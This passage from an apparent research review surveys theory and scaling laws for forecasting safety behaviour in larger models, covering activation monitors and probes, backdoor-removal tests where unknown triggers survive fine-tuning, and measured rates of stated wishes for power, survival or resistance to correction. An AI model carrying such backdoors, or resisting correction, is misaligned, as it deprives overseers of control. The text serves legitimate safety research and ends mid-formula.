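Under muP, a theorist can't expand around a frozen kernel and stop after a term or two. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) instead uses dynamical mean-field theory, another method from physics, which describes one typical component of a large system and the average effect of all the others on it.

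They begin by replacing the weights with two kernels for each layer. The feature kernel is the product of a unit's activations on two inputs, averaged over all units in the layer. The gradient kernel is the same average for the error signals that training sends backwards through the network. Together, the kernels determine the neural tangent kernel throughout training, and hence how the outputs change.

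At infinite width, averages over units no longer depend on the random start. Each unit in a layer then behaves as an independent draw from one distribution, which changes as training proceeds. In a network with one hidden layer, the signal entering a unit for input x at time t is

h(x, t) = h(x, 0) + γ₀ · ∫₀ᵗ Σₐ Δₐ(s) · k(x, a) · g(a, s) ds

The first term is the Gaussian signal from the random starting weights. The second sums what the unit has learned from each training input a at each earlier time s. Each contribution is the product of the remaining error Δₐ (the target minus the output), the similarity k between a and the input being evaluated, and the unit's own error signal g. The constant γ₀ controls how strongly the network learns features. At γ₀ = 0 the features stay fixed, and γ₀ = 1 reproduces Yang and Hu's muP limit.

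The equations are circular because the units' behaviour depends on the kernels, which are averages over the units. To solve them, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, draw a large sample of units that obey the equations for those kernels, average over the sample to get new kernels, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. A solution of this kind is called self-consistent.

One case needs no sampling. For a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated training inputs, the size Δ of the remaining error follows

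dΔ/dt = −2 · √(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) · Δ

where y is the size of the target and the initial error. The square root is the strength of the feature kernel in the direction of the target. It begins at 1 and rises to √(1 + γ₀²y²) as the error disappears. With y = 1, it ends at 1 if γ₀ = 0, at 1.41 if γ₀ = 1 and at 3.16 if γ₀ = 3. The width appears nowhere in the formula, so a sufficiently wide small network should develop the same feature, to the same strength, as a much larger one.

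The earlier programme is the low-richness end of this theory, where γ₀ is small and the relative change in the neural tangent kernel is proportional to γ₀²L. Neural tangent scaling corresponds to γ₀ = 1/√n, so the change is again proportional to L/n. At γ₀ = 1, in a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, the leading correction no longer matched actual training, but the self-consistent solution did.

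The theory requires too much computation to be used directly on language models. For P training examples and T steps, the computing time grows as P³T³. With 1,000 of each, that is about 10¹⁸ operations, and training a network would take less computation unless its width were far above a million. Like Roberts and Yaida's corrections, the theory is more useful for showing what form a trend should take than for calculating its values.

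### Corrections of order 1/n around the new limit

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks*, then worked out how a finite network departs from this limit. The probability that a network of width n has a given set of kernels q is proportional to exp(n·S(q)), where S doesn't depend on width and is largest at the infinite-width solution. Doubling n squares every ratio of probabilities, so the distribution tightens around that solution. For a kernel entry or an output, this gives

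average over random starts = limit + b/n + …

variance over random starts = v/n + …

Here b and v depend on the richness, the depth, the data and the time in training. The series is in powers of 1/n only, so it doesn't require feature learning to be weak. The limit already includes feature learning, whereas Roberts and Yaida's corrections had to account for both feature learning and the error.

A developer releases a single network, so the spread across networks matters more than the shift in the average. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the shift ten times smaller, but it makes the typical deviation of one network only about 3.2 times smaller. A typical deviation of 5% at the smaller width would still be about 1.6% at the larger one.

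The variance v depends on the sampling noise from averaging over a finite number of units and on how a disturbance in one kernel spreads to later layers, to the training errors and back to the kernels. In networks with one hidden layer, stronger feature learning increases the sampling noise but lowers the final variance of the predictions, because the spreading disturbances partly cancel over time. The effect is less consistent in deeper networks. In a four-layer linear network, stronger feature learning sometimes produced a larger peak in the variance of the training error, although the final kernels became less noisy relative to their size.

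More data makes the approximation worse. In a two-layer linear model of width n trained repeatedly on P examples, the average shifts by order 1/n, but the variance adds an error of order P/n. At width 1,000, P/n is 0.01 for 10 examples and 1 for 1,000 examples, where the leading correction fails. If every training example is new, which is closer to how language models are pretrained, the number of input dimensions replaces P. Nobody knows what number to use for natural text, whose dimensions are far from independent. The theory was less accurate on a realistic image task, where finite width slowed training even after Bordelon and Pehlevan averaged the outputs of eight networks, and terms beyond 1/n mattered at widths of around 100 and below.

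### A monitor as a test case

This theory comes close to predicting some safety findings. Suppose a team trains a linear classifier on a model's internal activations as a monitor to detect when the model is about to give a harmful answer. Yang and Hu point out that training a new linear layer on fixed features depends on those features only through their kernel. If the feature kernel converges as width grows under muP, the monitor's output on a given prompt should converge too, provided the team trains it on the same examples with comparable settings.

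The team could then train models at widths of 500, 1,000 and 2,000, with several random starts at each, and fit the monitor's average score as a limit plus b/n. The spread between random starts would show how far a single large model's score might fall from the average. The team could test the forecast at width 4,000 before relying on it. This would do much to justify the extrapolation, because the measured quantity is the monitor's own output and needs no separate link to a kernel. Neither Yang and Hu nor Bordelon and Pehlevan tried this method on a safety monitor.

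It would also apply only to models with the same depth, data and number of training steps, and developers usually change at least some of these when they scale up. Simon and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide network with a fixed dataset can fit its data perfectly, and so does not reproduce the scaling laws seen across model sizes. They expect a theory of those laws to need limits in which data and parameters grow together. Such limits exist for simplified models with random data, but nobody has derived one for a language model.

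### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, including Bordelon and Karkada, set out the fullest version of this outlook in April 2026. They expect a theory they call "learning mechanics" and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging.

The first is that some simplified networks have exact solutions. Deep linear networks, for instance, learn the strongest patterns in their data first. The second is the success of limits such as infinite width. The third is that some measured quantities follow simple laws. Test loss falls as a power law, and under full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and stays near it. The fourth is progress in explaining training settings, with muP as the main example. The last is that different systems often end up alike. As language models improve, their internal representations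 become more similar to those of vision models, although how similar they appear depends heavily on the measure used.

The evidence is strongest for particular quantities in particular settings. The Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that real networks approximate infinite ones, would extend it to a theory of large models in general. According to Simon and colleagues, a general benefit of finite size that networks cannot obtain in any other way would refute the hypothesis. Feature learning once looked like such a benefit because it vanished in the kernel limit, but networks still learn features in the muP limit.

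They have modest hopes for what a theory of training could do for AI safety. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables worth describing. They also hope it could support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the internal workings of trained networks. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, or that a mechanism is located in a small part of the network. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. Neither proposal involves predicting the harmful behaviour of a larger model.

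Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case, and they expect the theory to describe aggregate statistics. This doesn't rule out the hypothetical team's question, since a rate of 2% is an average over trials. But the programme doesn't aim to guarantee that a model will never behave in a certain way.

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the field is now much larger, that modern networks are new and unusually easy to measure, and that other sciences took decades too. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't indicate when a usable theory will arrive. Another objection is that theorists understand only primitive networks. They concede that extending the theory to language models will take considerable time, but point out that partial theories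 already help researchers choose learning rates and design training algorithms. They also agree that the field needs a theory of data, but argue that it needs a theory of how networks learn from data as well.

Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human scientists working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs. They add that AI safety will need some human oversight, and that a theory people can understand would give the overseers a starting point. The argument about oversight holds even if AI systems do work out the theory first.

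The objection most relevant to safety findings is that high-level behaviour is what matters and a theory of kernels and weights is too fine-grained to capture it. Simon and colleagues reply by comparing learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They place their own theory, learning mechanics, furthest from psychology and rely on interpretability to connect the two, though they describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. A numerical forecast of harmful answers would need quantitative connections from learning mechanics to interpretability and from interpretability to psychology.

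## The view that renormalization separates what matters from what does not

Critics of learning mechanics object that a theory of kernels and weights is too fine-grained to capture what a model does. Renormalization is physicists' standard way of working out which details a coarser description can leave out, and some researchers hope to apply it to neural networks.

### A renormalization step

Each step of renormalization consists of removing the finest detail, rescaling the rest so it can be compared with the original, and finding the new values of the couplings, which are the quantities that describe the system.

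The central limit theorem, which makes wide random networks Gaussian, gives a simple example. Take a large collection of independent random numbers with variance 1. Replace each pair by its sum, which throws away the difference between the two, and divide by √2 to bring the variance back to 1. Let μ be the mean and let c = E[(x − μ)⁴] − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. After one step,

μ′ = √2 · μ  and  c′ = c/2

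Coin flips that score +1 or −1 start with c = −2, and a uniform distribution with variance 1 starts with c = −1.2. The last column shows a collection whose mean starts slightly above zero.

| Steps | Numbers combined | c, coin flips | c, uniform | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −1.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 32 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0.32 |
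| 14 | 16,384 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | 1.28 |

The step leaves a Gaussian with mean zero unchanged, so this Gaussian is a fixed point. Near it, a perturbation is irrelevant if it shrinks at every step, as c does, relevant if it grows, as the mean does, and marginal if it does neither.

Coin flips and uniform numbers start out quite different but are almost indistinguishable after ten steps. Physicists call this universality. It is why a magnet and a boiling fluid can follow the same laws near their critical points, even though their molecules have little in common.

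Universality among language models would be very useful for safety research. If two models differed only in irrelevant ways, their large-scale behaviour would agree, and a team could study the cheaper one after matching the relevant quantities. But two models could look alike in every test at one level of detail and still differ in something relevant. The last column of the table shows how a small relevant difference can grow. A mean of 0.01 is easy to overlook in a single number, but after 14 steps it exceeds the typical spread of 1.

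### Finding the fine detail in a network

In a magnet, neighbouring atoms are the natural things to average together. Networks offer no such obvious choice, and theorists have tried several.

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner developed the correspondence between networks and quantum field theory, in which a network's output acts as a field and its input space as physical space. *Renormalization Redux*, a post on using field theory to interpret AI systems, contrasts their approach with that of Roberts and Yaida. Halverson and colleagues tie the renormalization flow to a scale in the input space, such as the range of brightness in an image, while Roberts and Yaida follow a flow through the layers, with each layer as one step. The post lists at least three competing scales in a network: its width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data.

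Another line of work treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which each new observation narrows the range of plausible models. Erbin and colleagues contributed to this work, and Berman, Klinger and Stapleton proposed a version called Bayesian renormalization. Discarding data runs the inference backwards. This removes detail without needing a notion of physical distance, because models that can't be distinguished using the remaining data merge into one.

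Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel instead removed the patterns that a network has too little data to learn. They left out the rescaling step, which is needed to tell whether a perturbation has grown or shrunk. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) added that step in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. Their version is the most relevant to extrapolation because it compares systems trained on different amounts of data.

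### How much a network can learn from P examples

Peraza Coppola and colleagues start from a very wide network in the lazy regime, where a fixed kernel describes learning. They split the kernel into modes, which are patterns over the inputs, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each mode has an eigenvalue λₖ that measures how readily the network produces that pattern. Low-numbered modes have large eigenvalues and count as coarse, and high-numbered ones count as fine. For many real datasets the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law,

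λₖ ∝ k^(−(1+α))

If yₖ is the amount of mode k in the function the network is meant to learn, then after training on P examples its average output contains

fₖ = [λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)] · yₖ

where κ sets the strength of noise and regularization in training. If Pλₖ is much larger than κ, the bracket is close to 1 and the network has learned the mode. If Pλₖ is much smaller than κ, the bracket is close to 0. (The sentence after this formula in the paper swaps the two cases by mistake, but the paper's later analysis agrees with the formula.) The network has learned exactly half of the mode numbered

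k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

If α = 1, κ = 1 and λₖ = 1/k², a network learns about 100 modes from 10,000 training examples and about 1,000 modes from 1,000,000 examples.

| Mode | Share learned from 10,000 examples | Share learned from 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The right-hand column repeats the left-hand one a row lower, because the share learned depends only on the ratio of k to k_P. The two systems look the same once the modes are relabelled. Physicists call this property self-similarity, and it produces a scaling law. If the squared size of yₖ falls as k^(−(1+β)), the error from modes the network has not learned falls as P^(−β/(1+α)). With α = 1 and β = 1, a hundredfold increase in data cuts this error tenfold.

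### Classifying a weak non-linearity

Real networks depart from this Gaussian description. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add one departure, a term proportional to the square of the total squared error:

P · U · [Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)²]²

The constant U sets the strength of this term, which can come from finite width or from a fourth-power term in the loss. They think many different departures plausibly reduce to the same leading term with different values of U, as often happens in physics.

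Peraza Coppola and colleagues then remove the finest modes, relabel the rest and calculate how U changes. In an ordinary field theory, keeping one mode in every ℓ would multiply the coupling by a single power of ℓ. Here the modes are discrete and the added term links all of them, so different contributions grow at different rates. The calculation therefore gives a range of exponents, which they call a scaling interval. In their simplest case, where β = 1 + α, it runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. With α = 1 and β = 2, removing half the modes multiplies the effect of U by between 8 and 16. The whole interval is above zero, so the non-linearity is relevant.

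The perturbation U is relevant, but its growth is limited. The removal of modes stops at k_P, since below that point the data largely determine what the network does. More data raises k_P, so fewer modes are removed and U grows less. The network therefore becomes more nearly Gaussian as the dataset grows, and two networks with different values of U become more alike, which is a form of universality.

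The approach to the Gaussian fixed point can be slow. To first order in U, the predicted error is

Gaussian error · [1 + c₁ · P^(−β/(1+α)) + c₂ · P^(−α/(1+α))]

where c₁ and c₂ are proportional to U and don't depend on P. With α = 1 and β = 2, a hundredfold increase in data shrinks the two corrections by factors of 100 and 10. The simulations in the paper use α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, for which the same increase shrinks them by only 3.2 and 2.2. Reducing the slower one tenfold would take a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues accept that the corrections may still be significant for any realistic dataset, so a team could not assume that a larger model had reached the universal limit.

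If β is negative, the c₁ term grows with P and the Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable. This happens when the target function has so much fine detail that its total size, summed over all modes, is infinite. Peraza Coppola and colleagues note that this result agrees with Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, who found that feature learning in two-layer linear networks changed the exponent of the learning curve in the same range of β. Whether more data makes two networks more alike therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

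### A small and a large dataset on one trajectory

As modes disappear, the couplings trace a trajectory. Two systems on the same trajectory have the same coarse description, even if one includes much more detail. Peraza Coppola and colleagues propose using this to relate small experiments to large ones, including to transfer training settings between them.

They tested it by simulating two systems, one with 1,000 training examples and one with 500. With κ and U unchanged, the smaller dataset gave larger errors. They then used the flow equations to choose new values of κ and U for the smaller system. Without the non-linearity, halving the data would mean halving κ, and the non-linearity lowers κ a little further. U roughly doubles, which keeps P · U about the same. With these values, the two systems' errors matched in the 500 modes they share, after adjusting for the number of examples.

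This is a real example of using theory to make a small system stand in for a larger one. But it covers only a factor of two and goes from large to small. The calculation also assumes regularization strong enough that training error and test error are the same, so it can't describe overfitting. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave changes in width to future work.

Even an exact match would give no direct information about the extra modes that a larger dataset makes learnable. In the earlier example, a network trained on 10,000 examples has learned only 1% of mode 1,000. If a harmful behaviour depended on that mode, this network would barely show it. Researchers could predict the behaviour only by assuming that the power laws for λₖ and yₖ continue, and these describe a mode's typical size but not its content.

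### Function space and grokking

Two papers from 2026 take renormalization in different directions. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* treats the infinite-width Gaussian limit as the fixed point and finite-width corrections as perturbations around it. On this view, networks with different architectures belong to the same universality class if they share a fixed point and the same relevant perturbations. The numerical checks use random networks and only confirm known rates of convergence to the Gaussian limit. The flow diagrams are schematic, and the paper doesn't calculate which corrections are relevant in any particular architecture. It therefore provides terms for describing networks more than a way to make predictions about them, and it leaves open how to remove detail in function space and how to treat trained networks.

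Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, studied grokking in trained networks. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only later, suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Their networks had 500 hidden units and learned addition modulo 97, in which the count returns to zero after 96.

Hidden units have no positions, so Chen and colleagues assigned them some. They measured how strongly each pair of units interacted in affecting the loss, then arranged the units in a line with strongly coupled ones close together. Merging neighbours in pairs reduced 500 units to 250. They compared the couplings before and after the merger for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay. They tracked two directions, which they identified with training time and weight decay, and both are relevant because differences between networks grew by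 a factor of about 1.6 along each.

Chen and colleagues derived five exponents from the two growth factors to describe how the network changes near the transition. Direct measurements agreed with these to within 10%, which is striking for such a simple procedure. But three of the measurements cover only about a threefold range of distance from the transition, which is narrow for establishing a power law. The experiment also has little to do with model size. They kept the number of hidden units at 500 and varied the modulus of the addition task to test how the transition sharpens with system size.

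### Scale-aware interpretability

The most direct attempt to use renormalization for AI safety began with a set of posts in March 2025. *Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025) proposes treating different aspects of a neural network as a complex statistical system. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme most fully.

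Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools with an adjustable level of detail. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features with only a few active at a time, already provide this somewhat. A small autoencoder might find a single feature for scientists, and a larger one might split it into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But the researcher chooses the autoencoder's size, and the resulting levels of detail need not match those the model uses.

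Under the proposal, a researcher would choose a set of features, a cutoff between coarse and fine ones, and an observable with an acceptable error. The procedure would return a smaller set of features, a ranking of their relevance to the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it left out. Greenspan and colleagues call the property they are looking for separation of scales. If X is the observable, h is the coarse description and δ is a change confined to the irrelevant directions, they want to show that

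|X(h, δ) − X(h, 0)| ≤ ε

In words, no such change can move the observable by more than ε. They want this to cover rare and potentially catastrophic changes too. The safety argument is that the tool could not then miss dangerous behaviour by discarding the details that cause it. If X were the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt and ε were 0.001, no change to the discarded features could raise that probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

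Obtaining such a bound is much harder than showing that small random changes have little effect. Suppose a monitor's score is a weighted sum over activations, and the discarded part has 10,000 directions, each with a weight of 0.001. A random change of length 1 in those directions typically moves the score by 0.001. A change of the same length aligned with the weights moves it by 0.1, a hundred times as much. Greenspan and colleagues suggest checking separation of scales by disturbing the irrelevant directions and watching the observable. In this example, random disturbances would badly underestimate ε, so the test would have to search for the worst direction.

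Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may choose the wrong way of ordering detail, or a cutoff that doesn't match what the model has learned. They add that some features may be dangerously irrelevant, a physics term for quantities that shrink as detail disappears but still affect large-scale behaviour. They see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that make universality work in physics. They expect rigorous bounds in toy models first, and warn that these may weaken in realistic ones. They leave the two main products they call for to future work: a toy model of renormalization and a general-purpose tool.

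### Doubts about the analogy

Sceptical readers of the 2025 proposals questioned how far the analogy with physics holds. One pointed out that renormalization works in only one direction. Many sets of fine details lead to the same coarse description, so the coarse description doesn't reveal the mechanism underneath. Supporters replied that they aim to map how a network's representations relate at different levels of detail, not to reverse the process. That aim is reasonable, but the objection still matters for safety because two models with different hidden mechanisms could share a coarse description. Only the bound on irrelevant directions would rule out a dangerous difference between them.

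The same reader doubted that a model turns from safe to dangerous in one clean transition. Large networks probably go through many transitions, and some important changes may not look like transitions. Supporters answered that the interesting ones, such as the change from memorizing to generalizing, are still worth classifying, and that physicists use critical points as landmarks even when studying systems far from them. These are reasons to do the research, but they don't show that it would detect a gradual change in behaviour.

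Attention is another difficulty because it lets distant parts of a text interact directly, while renormalization is easiest when each part of a system interacts mainly with its neighbours. Supporters said that long-range interactions require a different kind of renormalization but do not rule it out, and that a better measure of closeness might place interacting features near each other. Chen and colleagues' line of hidden units is a small example of such a measure, but it made interactions only partly local. The closest pairs of units were on average only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant pairs.

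A field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* asked what the regulator was, meaning the explicit rule by which physicists cut off the part of a calculation they don't trust. Physicists are expected to justify that rule. Two candidates were offered in reply, the ratio of depth to width and a scale in the data, with the caveat that relating them would take more work. Another commenter argued that nothing inside a network determines which details matter. Even its predicted tokens are an imperfect guide, since a model can wander off the subject and return without affecting anything a user cares about. Greenspan and colleagues deal with this by making the researcher choose the observable. Any guarantee then depends on that choice, so a bound on one measure of harm may not cover another.

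A further comment compared a trained network to a tiger. A physicist who knew the positions of all the tiger's molecules might work out its temperature, but would have trouble explaining its organs or predicting what it will do. The authors agreed that theories of nearly uniform systems are not enough, and said neither of them considers modern AI nearly Gaussian. They pointed to semiconductors, where physicists treat the regular crystal as a background and describe the nearest impurities one by one. Researchers might similarly describe a few specific circuits in a network individually and use a statistical theory for everything else, which is an appealing idea but so far only a hope.

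### From resolution to model size

Greenspan and colleagues use "scale" to mean the resolution of a description, or how much detail it keeps, which differs from its meaning in most discussions of larger models. They list width, learning rate and dataset size among the settings that "are not what we mean here", and treat them as controls that determine which broad regime a model is in. The kind of bound they seek would therefore apply to a particular model. A proof for a model with 1 billion parameters would not carry over to one with 100 billion, which might have different features and a different cutoff.

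Researchers could connect the two meanings by showing that making a model larger is itself an irrelevant change. According to Peraza Coppola and colleagues, a change in width is irrelevant or marginal if researchers can widen a network and then adjust its other settings so that the coarse description stays the same. They conjecture that the right adjustment is the one that preserves the relevant and marginal couplings at the point k_P of the smaller dataset.

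Knowing that finite-width corrections shrink as 1/n would not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coupling starts at 1/n and doubles with each step that removes half the detail. In a network of width 1,000 that is three steps from the coarse description, the coupling reaches 0.008. In a network of width 10,000 it starts ten times smaller, but if that network represents much finer detail and needs ten steps, it reaches 0.10. The wider network ends up further from the Gaussian limit at the level where people observe its behaviour. To predict this, a team has to know how quickly the coupling grows and how many steps each model needs, as well as the two widths.

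The team with a 2% rate of harmful answers could test this view by applying the same procedure for removing detail to models of several sizes, then checking whether the remaining couplings follow a trend and predict that rate. The team would also need to find ε separately at each size, since a bound that holds in small models could loosen as larger ones learn finer features.

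## The view that a safety measure's own scaling law is enough

The team could also skip the couplings and fit a curve directly to the rate of harmful answers. On this view, researchers should measure a safety quantity in models of several sizes, fit a scaling law to it, and test the law on a larger model left out of the fit. Bu and colleagues forecast pretraining loss this way, without a theory of the network. For safety, the approach is also attractive because researchers can extrapolate the behaviour of concern itself, so they don't have to link a kernel or a coupling to it.

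The number of trials limits how precise such a forecast can be. Canale calculates that with five model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range, the 95% margin of error on the fitted exponent is 0.87 times the scatter of the points around the line, measured in natural logarithms. A rate of 2% measured from 1,000 trials has a relative sampling error of about 22%, which gives a margin of about 0.19 on the exponent. Over a further hundredfold increase in size, that margin alone could make the forecast too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. With 10,000 trials at each size, the factor falls to 1.3 if sampling error is the only source of scatter.

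### Forecasting how well a probe will work

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) applies this approach to probes, monitors that read a model's internal activations, like the one in the muP example. Wu and Wei wanted to predict a probe's accuracy on a larger model before training the probe, and they fitted the trend instead of deriving it.

Public safety datasets were poorly suited to the task because on some, a probe with 32 labelled examples was already close to perfect, and others ran out of examples before the probe stopped improving. So Wu and Wei built six datasets of up to a million examples each. They cover false statements, sycophancy, violations of a content policy, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label.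 For instance, one harmful request is about printing passable twenty pound notes at home, and its harmless counterpart is about printing stage money.

They trained probes on 20 base models (pretrained but not post-trained) from five families, using between 32 and 1,000,000 labels. One probe design reads a single layer at the last token of the text, and the other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token. They measured error as the probability that a probe scores a random harmless example higher than a random harmful one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 0.

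For CC++ probes that detect false statements in the seven Qwen2.5 models, trained on a million labels, the fitted law is

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. It gives an error of 0.15 at 1 billion parameters and about 0.059 at 72 billion, where Wu and Wei measured 0.056. Each doubling of size lowers the error by about 14%, and no model lies more than 0.012 from the curve.

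With fewer labels the error is higher, and a second law describes how it falls towards E(N) as the number of labels D grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. For these probes B is about 3,400, so the error for a model with 1 billion parameters falls halfway from 0.5 to its floor after about 3,400 labels, and the error for one with 72 billion does so after about 400. This law is less accurate than the first. For the largest model at 790 labels, it gives an error of 0.21, but the measured error was 0.15. Over all 70 combinations of model and label count, the typical miss was 0.030 and the largest was 0.115.

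The same formulas fitted the other families, but with different constants. The last column below shows what each exponent would imply if the law still held over a hundredfold increase in size.

| Family | Sizes tested | Exponent | Error after doubling the size | Error after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | −0.41 | 76% of before | 15% of before |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | −0.34 | 79% | 21% |
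| Qwen2.5 | 7 | −0.22 | 86% | 37% |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | −0.17 | 89% | 45% |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | −0.10 | 93% | 62% |

A team therefore can't use an exponent measured on another model family. It can't use one measured on another task either, since within Qwen2.5 the error fell as N^(−0.16) for policy violations and as N^(−0.41) for harmful requests. However, error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, for both probe designs.

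Exponents fitted over a narrow range of model sizes are unreliable. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, some fits had error rising slightly with size, while the steepest had it falling as N^(−0.57). Fits to three neighbouring models gave exponents between −0.10 and −0.28, and over a hundredfold extrapolation in size, the predictions from those two exponents differ by a factor of 2.3. The estimates settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest, and the OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 models span a smaller range than that.

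In the held-out tests, the laws were fitted to the smallest three or more models in a family and used to predict the error of the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, plotted against the logarithm of size, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three models, and 10 of 12 were when it used six.

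As with the loss forecast, the extrapolation was short. The target was only about two to three times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the tests covered three families. A miss of 0.02 is also more than a third of the error measured at 72 billion parameters. Still, the laws were accurate enough to guide decisions. They predicted that CC++ would overtake the simpler probe at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and it did at 9,100. In 45 cases, either collecting more labels or moving to a larger model was clearly the cheaper way to reach a target error. The laws predicted the cheaper option correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with 38% and 44% for two formulas borrowed from research on pretraining loss.

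Probe error measures how easily a property can be read from a model's activations, regardless of how the model acts on that property. Wu and Wei themselves wrote the assistant's replies in their sycophancy, jailbreak and prompt-injection examples. The assistant agrees with the user in both halves of every sycophancy pair and refuses in both halves of every jailbreak and prompt-injection pair, so the label depends only on the claim or the request. Probes could therefore become more accurate with model size whether the models became more or less willing to comply.

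If a team's safety finding is a monitor's accuracy, probe error is nearly the right quantity to measure, although a deployed monitor also has to keep false alarms rare. Such a monitor would also usually be used on a post-trained model. In the one post-trained family with enough model sizes to fit a scaling law, the simpler probe's exponent for false statements was −0.30, compared with −0.27 for the base models. The team that found a 2% rate of harmful answers can't use a scaling law for probe error to predict that rate in a larger model.

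### The cost of correcting a larger model

Canale works with a quantity closer to behaviour. The alignment burden is the effort needed to bring one kind of risk down to a fixed target, and the proposed law is

B(N) = a · N^α

If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, a burden takes up a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Each combination of risk, training method and test has its own exponent.

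A first estimate came from data that Howe and colleagues released on Pythia text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. When Canale left the largest size out of the fit, the compute that size needed fell within the 95% prediction interval. However, the smaller classifiers had trained for more rounds than the larger ones, so the training recipe changed along with the size.

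Canale then preregistered an analysis and decision rule and ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The pilot used one fine-tuning recipe at every size and counted the training compute needed to reach each target. The backdoor tests, in which a planted phrase makes the model give a fixed hostile reply, stopped at 14 billion parameters. The intervals below are wide enough to hold for all the analyses together.

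| Risk | Target | Exponent α | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | at most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | below 1 |
| Stated wish for power, wealth or survival, or resistance to correction | at most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | below 1 |
| Sycophancy | at most 55% agreement | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | at most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
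| Backdoor, trigger unknown | at most 10% | no estimate | none | undetermined |

The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest. With these exponents, the compute needed to correct the second risk grows about 11-fold over that range, and the compute needed to correct sycophancy grows about 83-fold.

A single run strongly affected the sycophancy result. The pilot's only run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the runs at 14 and 32 billion. Two runs added later did not, and including them lowered the exponent to 0.83. The interval of 0.52 to 1.15 still leaves the question open.

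The backdoor tests failed for a more basic reason. When the trainer knew the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the trainer didn't know it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, so researchers couldn't fit a law to the number of examples needed. They can fit a law only to failures they can find and measure, and in practice they wouldn't know the trigger.

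A scaling law for burden, the number of examples needed to correct a behaviour, also can't replace a law for the behaviour itself. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose with model size from 61% to 96%, yet the burden stayed roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and fell at 14 and 32 billion. False answers became rarer with size, falling from 53% to 12%, so the larger models started close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the result became undetermined.

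The two favourable results replicated on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, though the one for stated dispositions depended on the smallest model. All these tests asked the model to choose between two lettered answers. Canale did not test free-form answers and draws no conclusion about current frontier models.

### When small models mislead a fit

In the pilot, the exponents were higher among larger models. Without the two smallest sizes, the exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.18 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.71 for stated dispositions. A curved fit put the second at 0.99 by 72 billion parameters. These later analyses were exploratory, but Canale proves that such a rise is what one should expect if the burden is a sum of several power laws:

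B(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

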